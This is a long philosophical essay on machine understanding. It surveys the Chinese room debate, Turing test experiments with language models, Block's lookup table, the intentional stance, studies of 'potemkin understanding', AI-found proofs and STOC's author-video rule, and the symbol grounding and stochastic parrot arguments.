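Churchland and Churchland agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They denied that this shows anything about programs in general, and made up a parallel argument to explain why. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic at the time could have argued as follows:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
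3. Forces by themselves are not the same thing as luminance, and are not enough to produce it.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism are not the same thing as light, and are not enough to produce it.

To support the third premise, the critic waves a magnet up and down in a dark room. If Maxwell is right, this should produce electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark. Maxwell was right, and the moving magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is about 10¹⁵ times too low to see. At one wave per second, each wave would be 300,000 kilometres long. Somebody who relied on the room looking dark would have rejected a true theory. The Churchlands think Searle makes the same mistake when he relies on his room seeming to contain no understanding.

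Searle replied that the two cases are not alike. Physics explains how electromagnetic waves cause the effects of light, but symbols, considered purely as symbols, have no power except to bring about the next step of the program. A computer's hardware does have physical powers, but if those produce a mind, the program alone isn't enough and strong AI is still false.

The philosopher David Chalmers parodied this way of thinking. Recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The conclusion is false because following a recipe is a physical process that can produce something crumbly, even though the recipe itself is not. Running a program is also a physical process, in which some voltages cause others. A defender of strong AI can say that the program specifies a causal organisation, that many different materials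 can have this organisation, and that it is what matters for understanding. The parody leaves open whether a mind needs particular materials, since a cake recipe does not work with sand. But it does show that a program's being formal is no reason, by itself, to think that running it can't produce understanding.

Philosophers also disagree about whether speed matters. Daniel Dennett thinks the Chinese room is too slow to be intelligent, since a creature that can't keep up with its surroundings soon dies. Tim Maudlin sees no reason why slowness should prevent thinking. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

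### Storms and sums

Searle argued that we have no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. He later added that a simulated stomach can't digest a pizza.

He is right about storms and stomachs. A computer simulating the weather stores numbers for pressure and humidity but produces no rain. Winfield's aircraft really flies because it pushes against real air, which a flight simulator does not do. But simulating some other activities seems to amount to doing them. If a computer simulates a pocket calculator and displays 56 for 7 × 8, then 56 is the actual product. If it simulates a chess player and checkmates me, I have lost. Likewise, a program that answers a letter has produced an actual reply.

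In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers calls mentality an "organizational invariant", meaning that anything with the same pattern of causes and effects has the same mental states, whatever it is made of. On this view, a mind is like a sum, which seems to depend only on how its steps are related, and unlike a storm, which depends on water.

Searle does not accept that a computer does sums. It prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", but he says it has no idea that "4" means 4. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed that adding machines don't literally add, and that people use them to add. On this view, the simulated calculator matches the real one only because neither does arithmetic without a person to interpret the display. Comparing understanding to a storm or to a sum therefore can't settle the dispute, because the first comparison already assumes that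 understanding depends on the right material and the second assumes that it doesn't.

The answer also depends on what we mean by understanding. If it is an ability, it is like a sum, because a simulated mechanic's correct diagnosis of a real engine can be used to repair the engine. If it is the right internal organisation, it is also like a sum, as long as the simulation reproduces that organisation. If it is a conscious grasp, we don't know whether it is like a sum, because nobody has established what consciousness depends on. Searle's comparison is therefore most persuasive about conscious understanding, and his later writings on the room increasingly concerned consciousness.

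### Whether a wall can run a program

Searle came to think that his Chinese room argument had conceded too much by assuming that a computer really runs a program. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* denied that this is a fact about the computer itself. Engineers choose which voltage counts as 1 and which as 0, and they could use something other than electricity. One writer had described logic gates made with cats, mice and cheese, and another had suggested pigeons trained to peck in the right order. A carburettor could not be made from pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. Mass is a physical feature of an object, but Searle concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer who assigns it. He even said that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure.

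If he is right, there is no fact about whether a brain runs a program, so scientists could not explain the mind by discovering a program there. Such an explanation would also be circular, because it would need an observer who already had a mind.

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) answers the philosopher Hilary Putnam's more detailed version of the claim. Putnam considers an ordinary object, such as a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07, and a very simple program that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Putnam labels whatever states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and those in the other minutes "B". Under these labels, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the program requires.

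Chalmers objects that the rock matches only the record of a single run, while a program also determines what would happen in circumstances that never arise. Even if the Emotional Dog spends an afternoon alone, a touch at any moment would have switched it to "petted". We could label the rock's states afterwards to match the dog's log for that afternoon, but stroking the rock would not have put it into the state we labelled "petted". By Chalmers's definition, a system runs a program only if its physical states correspond to the program's states and cause one another in the way the program specifies, for every combination of state and input, including those that never occur.

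Even this was not strict enough, because Chalmers found that any object containing a clock and a dial would count as running every program that takes no input. So he required each part of the program's state to correspond to a separate region of the object, with the regions affecting one another as the program specifies. A contrived object can still meet these conditions if every part keeps a record of what all the parts were doing, but it has to keep growing. With three parts, it triples in size at each step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that such objects are logically possible and that his definition needs a further condition to exclude them.

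Searle had anticipated some of this. He thought a stricter definition that took account of causes could probably rule out the claim that the wall runs Wordstar, but he insisted that someone would still have to assign a computational role to a physical state. Chalmers accepts a weaker version of this point, which is that one machine can run several programs at once and we choose which of them to talk about. But our choice does not make a description true of the machine. Searle says that hearts pump blood whatever anyone calls it. If a touch would change the dog's state in a certain way, that seems to be a fact of the same kind.

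A remaining difficulty is whether it matters what a system would have done with different inputs. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given program on a given run. If a person's experience at this moment depends only on what is happening in the brain, it is hard to see why the brain's response to some other input should matter. Maudlin raises a similar puzzle about blocking a connection in an idle part of the system. This is a serious problem for theories that explain consciousness by computation. It matters less for understanding as an ability, because someone who understands Chinese must be able to answer questions that nobody happens to ask.

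Chalmers calls his definition the easier half of the job and does not claim it shows that computation is enough for a mind. But if causal organisation is enough, he thinks the Chinese room contains two minds, one arising from the man's brain and the other from the marks on the paper. The marks have their own causal organisation because each change in them depends on earlier marks in a regular way, even though the man has to make the changes.

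### When nobody writes the rules

In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed Searle's Chinese room thought experiment as useless because it assumed a program that could converse like a person, which he considered close to science fiction. Programs now converse fluently in Chinese, but they learned from text, without the rulebook that Searle imagined.

Suppose we give the man the weights of a language model instead of a rulebook. He does the model's arithmetic with pencil and paper, then looks up which character to hand back. A small model might have a billion weights and need one multiplication and one addition per weight to produce a token. At one operation per second, without sleep, he would need a little over 63 years per token, and he would learn no Chinese in the process.

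Searle made essentially this point about neural networks in 1990. One worker can compute, a step at a time, anything a network computes with many units working at once. He also imagined a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers, each doing the job of one unit. Churchland and Churchland replied that it doesn't matter if nobody in the gym understands Chinese, because no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English. They also calculated that a gym on the scale of a brain would need 10¹⁴ people, more than 10,000 times the Earth's population.

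The Churchlands thought that trained networks escape Searle's argument because they transform patterns of activity and do not basically work by applying rules to symbols. A language model does not basically apply rules to words, but its arithmetic is still a formal procedure, which is all Searle's first premise requires. Training is also a formal procedure, so given enough lifetimes, the man in Searle's room could adjust the weights himself and still not know what the text was about.

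Learning weakens Searle's explanation that a computer's apparent meaning comes from the minds of the people who program and use it. Schank's team wrote the restaurant script and knew what its symbols stood for, but nobody decided what the 300th number in a language model's vector should stand for. If some state inside the model represents restaurants, it doesn't do so because a programmer labeled it. Its meaning might still come from the people who wrote the training text, but that would need a separate argument.

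A system's history could matter too. Dretske held that states get genuine content through natural selection or learning, and that the states of most machines are like counterfeit money, which can look perfect but has the wrong origin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his account would apparently allow an artificial system to acquire the right history by learning. Schank's programs would fail this test because their scripts were written for them. A trained model might pass it if predicting text is the right kind of learning.

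The man's testimony is also weaker evidence when the program is a language model. He could have read Schank's restaurant script and seen everything the program relied on. A language model's organisation is spread over a billion or more numbers, and someone multiplying them one pair at a time would struggle to notice it. If the model had an internal state that linked hamburgers with waiters and bills, he could spend years computing that state without suspecting that it had anything to do with food.

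## What behaviour can show about understanding

In Searle's thought experiment, the people outside the room see only good answers in Chinese. The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 to judge machines on this kind of evidence. He replaced the question "can machines think?" with a game in which a human interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine. Each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the person, and the machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which. As Jones and Bergen (2026) recount in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Turing argued that we would then have no grounds for calling the person intelligent but not the machine.

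### What the Turing test measures

Jones and Bergen ran the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, who took turns as interrogator and human witness. After up to five minutes of messages, the interrogator had to choose which witness was human. Some of the language models received only a brief instruction to pass as human and background such as recent news. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

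Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person as the human 73 per cent of the time. They chose LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona 56 per cent of the time. Without the persona, the rates were 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 38 per cent for LLaMa. The rate for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules, was 23 per cent. When Jones and Bergen extended the conversations to 15 minutes, interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona in 59 per cent of its games and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

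The persona, a description of how an introvert types, doubled GPT-4.5's success, but it can hardly have doubled the model's understanding of what people said to it. Interrogators also tested understanding less than Turing had expected. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human being, and measures intelligence only indirectly.

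That idea can be out of date. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday speech differs greatly from the formal language. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona instructions. In 36 games, judges correctly identified the human 17 times, chose the model 16 times and were undecided three times. That is too few games to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as the mark of a person in 23 of their question-by-question assessments, and they were right in only two of those.

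Judges do better with speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people correctly told humans from machines in spoken dialogue about 73 per cent of the time. But an unnatural voice could give a machine away even if its words were convincing. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This looks more like a failure of understanding, though someone who had read a lot about climbing but never climbed might fail in the same way.

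Segersven and Henttonen think that critics who dismiss an AI system's fluent conversation as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence it takes. The philosopher Ned Block had tried to show that, in principle, fluent conversation need not take any competence.

### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981 Block described a machine that contains a table of conversations. Its programmers have thought of everything an interrogator could type, chosen a sensible reply to each, thought of everything the interrogator could type next, and so on up to a fixed length. The machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply. It would pass a Turing test of that length, but Block held that it has no intelligence of its own. Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy had made a similar objection to Turing's test in 1956.

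Block concluded that some kinds of internal structure do not produce intelligence, so there must be more to being intelligent than good conversation. He did not conclude that only one kind of structure can produce it.

Nobody could build the machine, because its table would be too large. Suppose the interrogator sends ten messages of 20 words each from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ possible messages. The table needs a reply for every possible series of ten messages, so it has about (10⁸⁰)¹⁰ = 10⁸⁰⁰ entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even at one atom per entry the builders would run out of material after the first message. Most of these messages are gibberish, but even if only ten words made sense at each position, the table would still need 10²⁰⁰ entries.

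If a language model with a trillion (10¹²) weights replies sensibly across a wide range of conversations, it must compute most of its replies in a far more compact way than Block's machine does. This rules out the objection that such models merely look up stored answers.

Using a compact method does not necessarily amount to understanding. A pocket calculator uses a small circuit to multiply any two numbers of up to eight digits, about 10¹⁶ pairs, but few people would say that it understands multiplication. A compact method could reflect how the subject is organised, or it could be a large collection of shortcuts that usually work. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out which.

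Block's table is impossible to build, but even an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute the claim that intelligence simply is the capacity to converse well. Because nobody could build the table, however, it gives us no reason to distrust conversation as evidence of intelligence.

### Predicting a system by its beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett noted that we could predict what an alarm clock will do from its physics, but it is much easier to assume that it works as designed. With a chess program, it is usually easier still to suppose that it knows the position and wants to win, and so will take an undefended queen. Dennett called this approach the *intentional stance*. He held that if treating something as having beliefs and desires reliably predicts its behaviour in many different circumstances, then it has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about whether it *really*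 has them.

This gives a practical test of understanding. Suppose someone tells a delivery robot that the bridge is closed. If the robot understands, it should take another route, warn a second robot heading for the bridge, and return to its old route when it hears that the bridge has reopened. If we can predict all of this by treating the robot as believing the message, Dennett would say that it understood the message. If the robot only stops whenever it hears the word "closed", those predictions will soon fail.

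Some critics complain that Dennett's view makes belief far too common. We can predict what a thermostat will do by saying that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very simple case, with a handful of "beliefs" about one thing, and thought it differed from us only in degree. People who find this absurd usually think that a belief must mean something to the believer. Dennett denied that beliefs have any such meaning beyond what the pattern of behaviour supports.

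Another objection is that a useful prediction can rest on a fiction. Dennett answered that the patterns such predictions rely on are real. He imagined Martians who could predict the motion of every particle in a stockbroker's body. They would foresee the exact finger movements that place an order for 500 shares, but would miss that a phone call or a note would have placed the same order. Someone who knows what the stockbroker wants can see what these actions have in common.

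Language models make this second complaint harder to answer. Interrogators could predict much of what GPT-4.5 typed by treating it as a 19-year-old introvert, but no such person existed to hold those beliefs. Dennett could reply that these predictions hold only for a short chat. A real 19-year-old attends classes and has friends who remember last weekend, so we could check what the 19-year-old said against what they did. This seems a good reply, but it means that a successful conversation of five or 15 minutes is too little evidence of belief.

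Block's machine is a problem for Dennett too, because the intentional stance would predict its replies very well. He can point out that the machine could never exist, which protects his view as a guide to real systems. That reply is less convincing as a defence of the claim that beliefs are nothing more than what the stance reveals.

### Understanding as an ability

On one view, understanding is an ability, like a mechanic's skill with unfamiliar engines, and can be defined without referring to beliefs. An ability is more than a record of past successes. A mechanic still understands engines while asleep, and a student who guesses ten answers correctly doesn't understand the subject, because the next ten guesses would probably be wrong.

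This view treats understanding as a matter of degree and does not require consciousness. *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (Masley, 2026) compares thinking with lifting. Before there were machines, only people and animals lifted things, but nobody now objects that a forklift doesn't really lift. Masley also points out that someone who can't think as Einstein did can still think.

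The comparison works if understanding, like lifting, depends only on what gets done, which opponents deny. If a crate ends up on the shelf, something has lifted it, but a correct sentence about grief could come from a person who understands grief or from a parrot.

A more specific objection is that a calculator can multiply but doesn't seem to understand multiplication. A defender can answer that the calculator has only a small part of the ability, since it can't tell that a problem about tiling a floor calls for multiplication or explain why 7 × 8 equals 8 × 7. This answer works less well against Block's machine, because its table could contain good responses to both the tiling problem and the request for an explanation. The defender must either accept that the table would understand or require the ability to come from the right kind of process. The second choice makes internal organisation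 part of understanding.

Some people also seem to understand things they cannot do. A retired tennis coach may understand a serve better than any of her pupils but no longer be able to hit one. A defender of the ability view can reply that the relevant ability is seeing what is wrong with a serve and explaining how to fix it. That is reasonable, but it means we have to decide which abilities count. The choice often makes little difference for people, because someone who can explain an idea can usually also apply it, but a language model can have one of these abilities without the other.

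### Correct definitions, wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues studied models that define a concept correctly and then misuse it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that short exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one or two questions will reveal the mistake. Let *X* be all the texts relevant to a concept such as the haiku, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation *f* assigns 1 to each text it counts as valid and 0 to the rest, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if any human interpretation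 that agrees with *f*\* on *S* must be *f*\* itself. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* but not on all of *X*.

A correct definition is good evidence that a person understands a concept if people who misunderstand it rarely define it correctly. It is weaker evidence for a language model, which has trained on a great many definitions and may produce a correct one whether or not it can use the concept.

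The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They then asked each model to judge whether examples fitted a concept, to produce examples that met given conditions, and to edit a text so that it did or did not fit the concept. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The table shows how often they then made mistakes using the concepts they had defined correctly.

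| Model | Classify (1 = guessing) | Produce (share wrong) | Edit (share wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Guessing would get half the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for those questions. The overall figure of 0.55 means about 28 per cent of the answers were wrong. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

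Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers. The forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study had no human comparison group. Its author still doubts that people would make mistakes as often as the models did. The post also questions the examples of psychological bias, 40 texts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioural scientists labelled the texts, but some of a model's "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with those labels.

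The researchers had partly anticipated the point about memorised definitions with a further analysis, which counted a concept only if the model had also classified several examples correctly. Even then, the model did only modestly better on ten more questions. So these models did have a gap between defining a concept and using it, but without human figures we can't say how unusual that is.

A model might misapply a concept because it has a stable but mistaken idea of it, or because it has no stable idea of it at all. To find out which, the researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. On a scale where 0 means a model's answers were always consistent and 1 means they were no more consistent than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude-3.5 scored 0.61, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1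 scored 0.03 and 0.04.

o3-mini did badly on a separate automated test, in which models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. Its rate was 0.66, on a scale where 1 again means chance. The same model looks highly coherent on the first measure and poor on this one, so neither gives a simple score for how well it grasps a concept.

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes a similar gap in arithmetic. Models correctly explained how to compare two decimals but did not reliably do it, even though Claude Sonnet 4 compared 9.90 and 9.11 correctly when using them as a teaching example. The paper calls this the reverse of what Dennett saw in living things, which can usually do something long before they comprehend it. "Comprehension" is a generous word here, however, because on the ability view, understanding a method includes using it as well as explaining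 it, and these models could reliably do only the explaining.

### Newer models

Later research suggests that newer models still have some of this weakness. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models on 491 concepts by asking each to produce something and later judge its own work. When models gave an example of a concept and then judged whether it was an example of that concept, agreement averaged 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.91.

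In another of their tests, which was only slightly different, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 and Opus 4.5 scored 0.31, with margins of error so wide that neither clearly did better than chance. A model could fail by writing a bad question or by choosing the wrong answer, but either way it had not carried the change through both steps.

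Consistency is also limited evidence of understanding, because someone can be consistently wrong, like a person who believes that a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables. In a set of medical cases, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had identified.

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to reason about worlds with invented physical laws. None of their 15 attempts passed overall, although some passed individual stages. Typically, a model correctly identified the new rule, that a quantity decayed exponentially with time, but then calculated its answer with a formula from ordinary physics. This is close to the original potemkin failure, because the model stated the rule but did not use it.

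Neither of these studies repeated the 2025 benchmark, so we don't know whether potemkin rates on it have fallen. The models are also not the newest, since by September 2026 Masley was describing Astra and Opus 5.5 as current.

### Proofs that nobody had written

These failures fit the common sceptical view that language models only retrieve and rephrase what people have written. Masley reports that many people who deny that AI can really think also expect that it will never discover anything new, or that it will do badly whenever it must extend a line of reasoning to an unfamiliar case.

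Results in mathematics have since clearly contradicted the simple version of this view. In 2026 researchers were using AI systems to solve important open problems, and the systems could not have retrieved the proofs because nobody had written them. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools had made it significantly easier to produce papers of this kind.

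An AI system can't find a long proof by blind trial and error. With ten possible moves at each of 100 steps, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try. A system that succeeds must be able to tell promising approaches from hopeless ones, and on the ability view this is a large part of understanding mathematics. A sceptic can still say that AI systems' new proofs combine techniques from existing papers. Most human proofs do that too, so reusing techniques doesn't rule out discovery.

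These proofs don't refute other sceptical claims. Searle could accept every one of them, because working with form alone is more effective in mathematics than anywhere else. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language by confirming that each step follows the rules, without regard to what the symbols mean. A correct proof therefore doesn't settle whether the symbols meant anything to the system that found it, or whether the system experienced anything in finding it. It also doesn't guarantee the same skill elsewhere, since a system could prove a difficult theorem and still use the wrong formula in an invented world.

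### Authors who cannot explain their papers

The STOC committee worried that people would give talks on their own results without being able to answer basic questions about them. Someone can now ask an AI system for a proof and submit it without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares about the answer. STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years.

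An author who publishes an AI system's proof without understanding it resembles the man in Searle's room, who gives good answers that he can't explain. The author's ignorance isn't evidence of whether the AI system understood the proof, since the author didn't find it. But such cases make a correct paper weaker evidence that the person named on it understands the result.

STOC responded by asking for different evidence. Its *Author Video Instructions* require every submission to include a video of about 20 to 30 minutes in which a listed author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties it had to overcome. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Authors can use AI to prepare the slides and organise the presentation, but an author must give it.

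The rule uses a good explanation as evidence of understanding, much as Mancoridis and colleagues use a keystone. A person who doesn't understand a proof will usually struggle to explain it for 20 minutes. The same talk from a language model would be weaker evidence, because the model may explain a method well and then fail to use it. The check is imperfect even for people, because an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote. Answers to unexpected live questions would be harder to fake.

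## How a symbol comes to be about something

The symbols in a proof may mean nothing to the AI system that found it, and the same doubt applies to ordinary words. Someone who asks a language model "Can my dog eat grapes?" takes the answer to be about dogs, but it is less clear what, if anything, makes it about dogs for the model.

*Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) points out that the symbols in a book mean nothing to the book. Their meaning is borrowed from readers, whereas a reader's thought about dogs has original meaning.

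A map's meaning is borrowed from the people who interpret it, but not all meaning can be borrowed. If those people's thoughts also needed an interpreter, and so on, no symbol would ever get a meaning. Some states must therefore have meaning of their own, and the puzzle is how they got it.

Suppose a robot dog's program compares each face its camera detects with its owner's face, which she stored when she first switched the dog on. If they match and the face fills enough of the picture, the program sets a state labelled "owner near" to 1, and the tail wags. The label has only the meaning it borrows from the people who use those words. The state is a harder case, because it changes when the owner walks in and it makes the tail wag. A language model presents the same difficulty. The word "dog" on the screen has at least borrowed meaning, but the vector the model computes for "dog" also affects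 its answer when someone asks whether a dog can eat grapes.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself and not be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) recounts. He named this question the *symbol grounding problem*.

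Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up a character and finds only other characters, looks those up, and finds more. After memorising the whole book, the learner could recite any definition but would not know which character stands for water. Scholars have deciphered dead scripts from texts alone, but they already had a language and knew what people tend to write about.

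*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) reads Searle's Chinese room as a challenge to explain how a system can understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not. Searle thought no program could produce such understanding. Harnad proposed a way to achieve it, starting with the senses.

When we look at a horse, it casts a pattern on our eyes, and we keep something like a copy of that pattern, which Harnad called an iconic representation. Comparing two such copies lets us tell whether two things look alike. To recognise a horse as a horse, we need a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from everything else. A name attached to this category is an elementary symbol, and we can combine such names to form new symbols. In Harnad's example, a child who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn that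 a zebra is a horse with stripes, and will then recognise a zebra the first time they see one.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains why Harnad wanted to join neural networks with symbolic programs, which were then rival kinds of AI. Neural networks could learn to link names to things but were poor at combining the names systematically, while symbolic programs could combine names but had no links to things.

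By this account, the robot dog has begun to make a symbol that is about something. Its camera image is the icon, its face-matching program picks out the features that distinguish its owner, and "owner near" is the name.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi set a stricter standard for a solution in 2005. They held that nobody may build meanings into the system or supply them from outside, and that the system may use only its own senses and procedures. Harnad's learner breaks this rule if a teacher tells it "horse" and "not a horse", because the teacher already has the category. The robot dog clearly breaks it, because its owner chose the face and its designers decided what a match would count as.

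### How many words need a direct link

A person doesn't need direct experience of what every word refers to. In Harnad's *Vector Grounding?*, "apples" is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle apples, and other words can be grounded indirectly, through descriptions. But the descriptions must eventually lead to words that the learner can connect with things. Otherwise, the learner will only go from one description to another without finding out what the words refer to.

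A five-word dictionary might define "dog" using "bark", "bark" using "dog", "young" using "old", "old" using "young", and "puppy" using "young" and "dog". Someone who has learned only "puppy", by having one pointed out, can't work out the other words from the definitions. Someone who starts with "dog" and "young" can work out the other three. So can someone who starts with "bark" and "old", by working out "dog" and "young" first and then "puppy". In general, a set of words is enough if it includes at least one word from every circle of definitions, because the remaining words can then be learned in some order, each from words already known.

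In a 2016 paper, Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues searched real dictionaries for the smallest set of words from which a learner could get all the others through definitions alone. Harnad puts its size at around 1,000 words. Different people can start from different sets, and most people probably ground far more words directly than they need to.

This result means that a language model with no senses may lack only a thousand connections out of a whole vocabulary, but no amount of text can supply them. People who have been blind from birth know a lot about colour from what others tell them. Harnad argues that they make sense of these descriptions using other words, which they have grounded by touch, hearing and movement, but that a model trained only on text has no such words to start from and so can't know about dogs in the same way.

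### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that language models are in much the same position as Harnad's dictionary reader. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell Bender and Koller's thought experiment in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering both castaways itself. Its replies may seem sensible, but it apparently doesn't know that the word "coconut" refers to coconuts.

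The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between the forms of a language, such as its written words, and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to communicate.
2. A system trained only on text has access only to forms and the patterns among them.
3. No learner, however intelligent, can work out the relation from the forms alone.
4. Therefore a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

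Many linguists accept the first premise, which is a definition. *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (Bender, 2024) also starts from the idea that languages pair form with meaning, whereas a language model learns only which sequences are likely.

Bender and Koller predicted that the castaways would eventually detect the octopus, because it would have nothing useful to say if one of them asked how to build a coconut catapult. This testable prediction has held up badly, since language models now answer such questions well. According to a reader's comment on the 2026 forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and Koller even thought a model trained only on text couldn't correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore change the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. This change rescues the argument, but it also means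 that no performance by the octopus could count against the claim that its words mean nothing to it.

The second premise is true, but the patterns contain more information than it suggests. People usually mention the nearer thing first ("here and there") and tell events in the order they happened. They write "red" near "orange" more often than near "green". Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the world people live in shapes what they write, so a system that learns the patterns in text learns something about the world's structure. Experiments are needed to find out how much of that structure models learn.

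The structure of a language doesn't fully determine what its words refer to. If the octopus found two signals related as "left" and "right" are, it could swap them throughout and hardly any of the pattern would change. Most words are less symmetrical, so attaching a few of them to the right things would narrow down what the rest refer to, much as a thousand grounded words are enough to learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions. But the octopus has no way to attach the first few.

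Stephen Downes, commenting on the article *You Are Not a Parrot*, complains that the octopus story assumes what it is supposed to prove. He argues that if human thought takes place in a neural network, then it too consists of reactions based on probability, and no separate part of the brain holds meanings. His complaint is fair against the third premise, which resembles Searle's claim that syntax is not enough for semantics. But the octopus is a better example than Searle's man in one respect, because it does all the learning and answering itself, so there is no larger system to credit with understanding.

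### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this view its best-known slogan. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and the paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". One practical worry was that people read fluent text as the work of someone who means it and can answer for it, and may do so even when there is no such person. Bender (2023) repeated the warning to a hospital audience in Toronto, saying that language models "only mimic language use, without understanding" and are misleadingly fluent.

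"Stochastic parrot" has since come to mean several things. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates seven claims made under that name, and argues that critics who lose the argument over one can switch to another without saying so. One claim is that a language model is a Markov chain, which picks each word using a record of which words have followed which. The post considers this refuted, because transformers build internal representations that apply well beyond their training text. A model that reads a fixed length of text is still technically a Markov chain if its current state includes everything it can read at once, but it computes its probabilities instead of looking them up in a table, as the old word-counting models did.

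Another claim is that models cannot change their beliefs because their weights are fixed after training. The post answers that models can already use new information in a conversation. Better engineering alone cannot refute the claim that a speaker must be answerable for what it says, and the post is more sympathetic to it. A reader pointed out that the list leaves out the connection between words and things, the part of the parrot claim that concerns grounding.

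Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", returned to the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2026. According to the post, she clarified that AI systems, as distinct from language models, are not stochastic parrots. She also defended the phrase as a guard against treating software as human. The post's author agrees that people do this too readily but doubts that the phrase was originally meant to warn against it.

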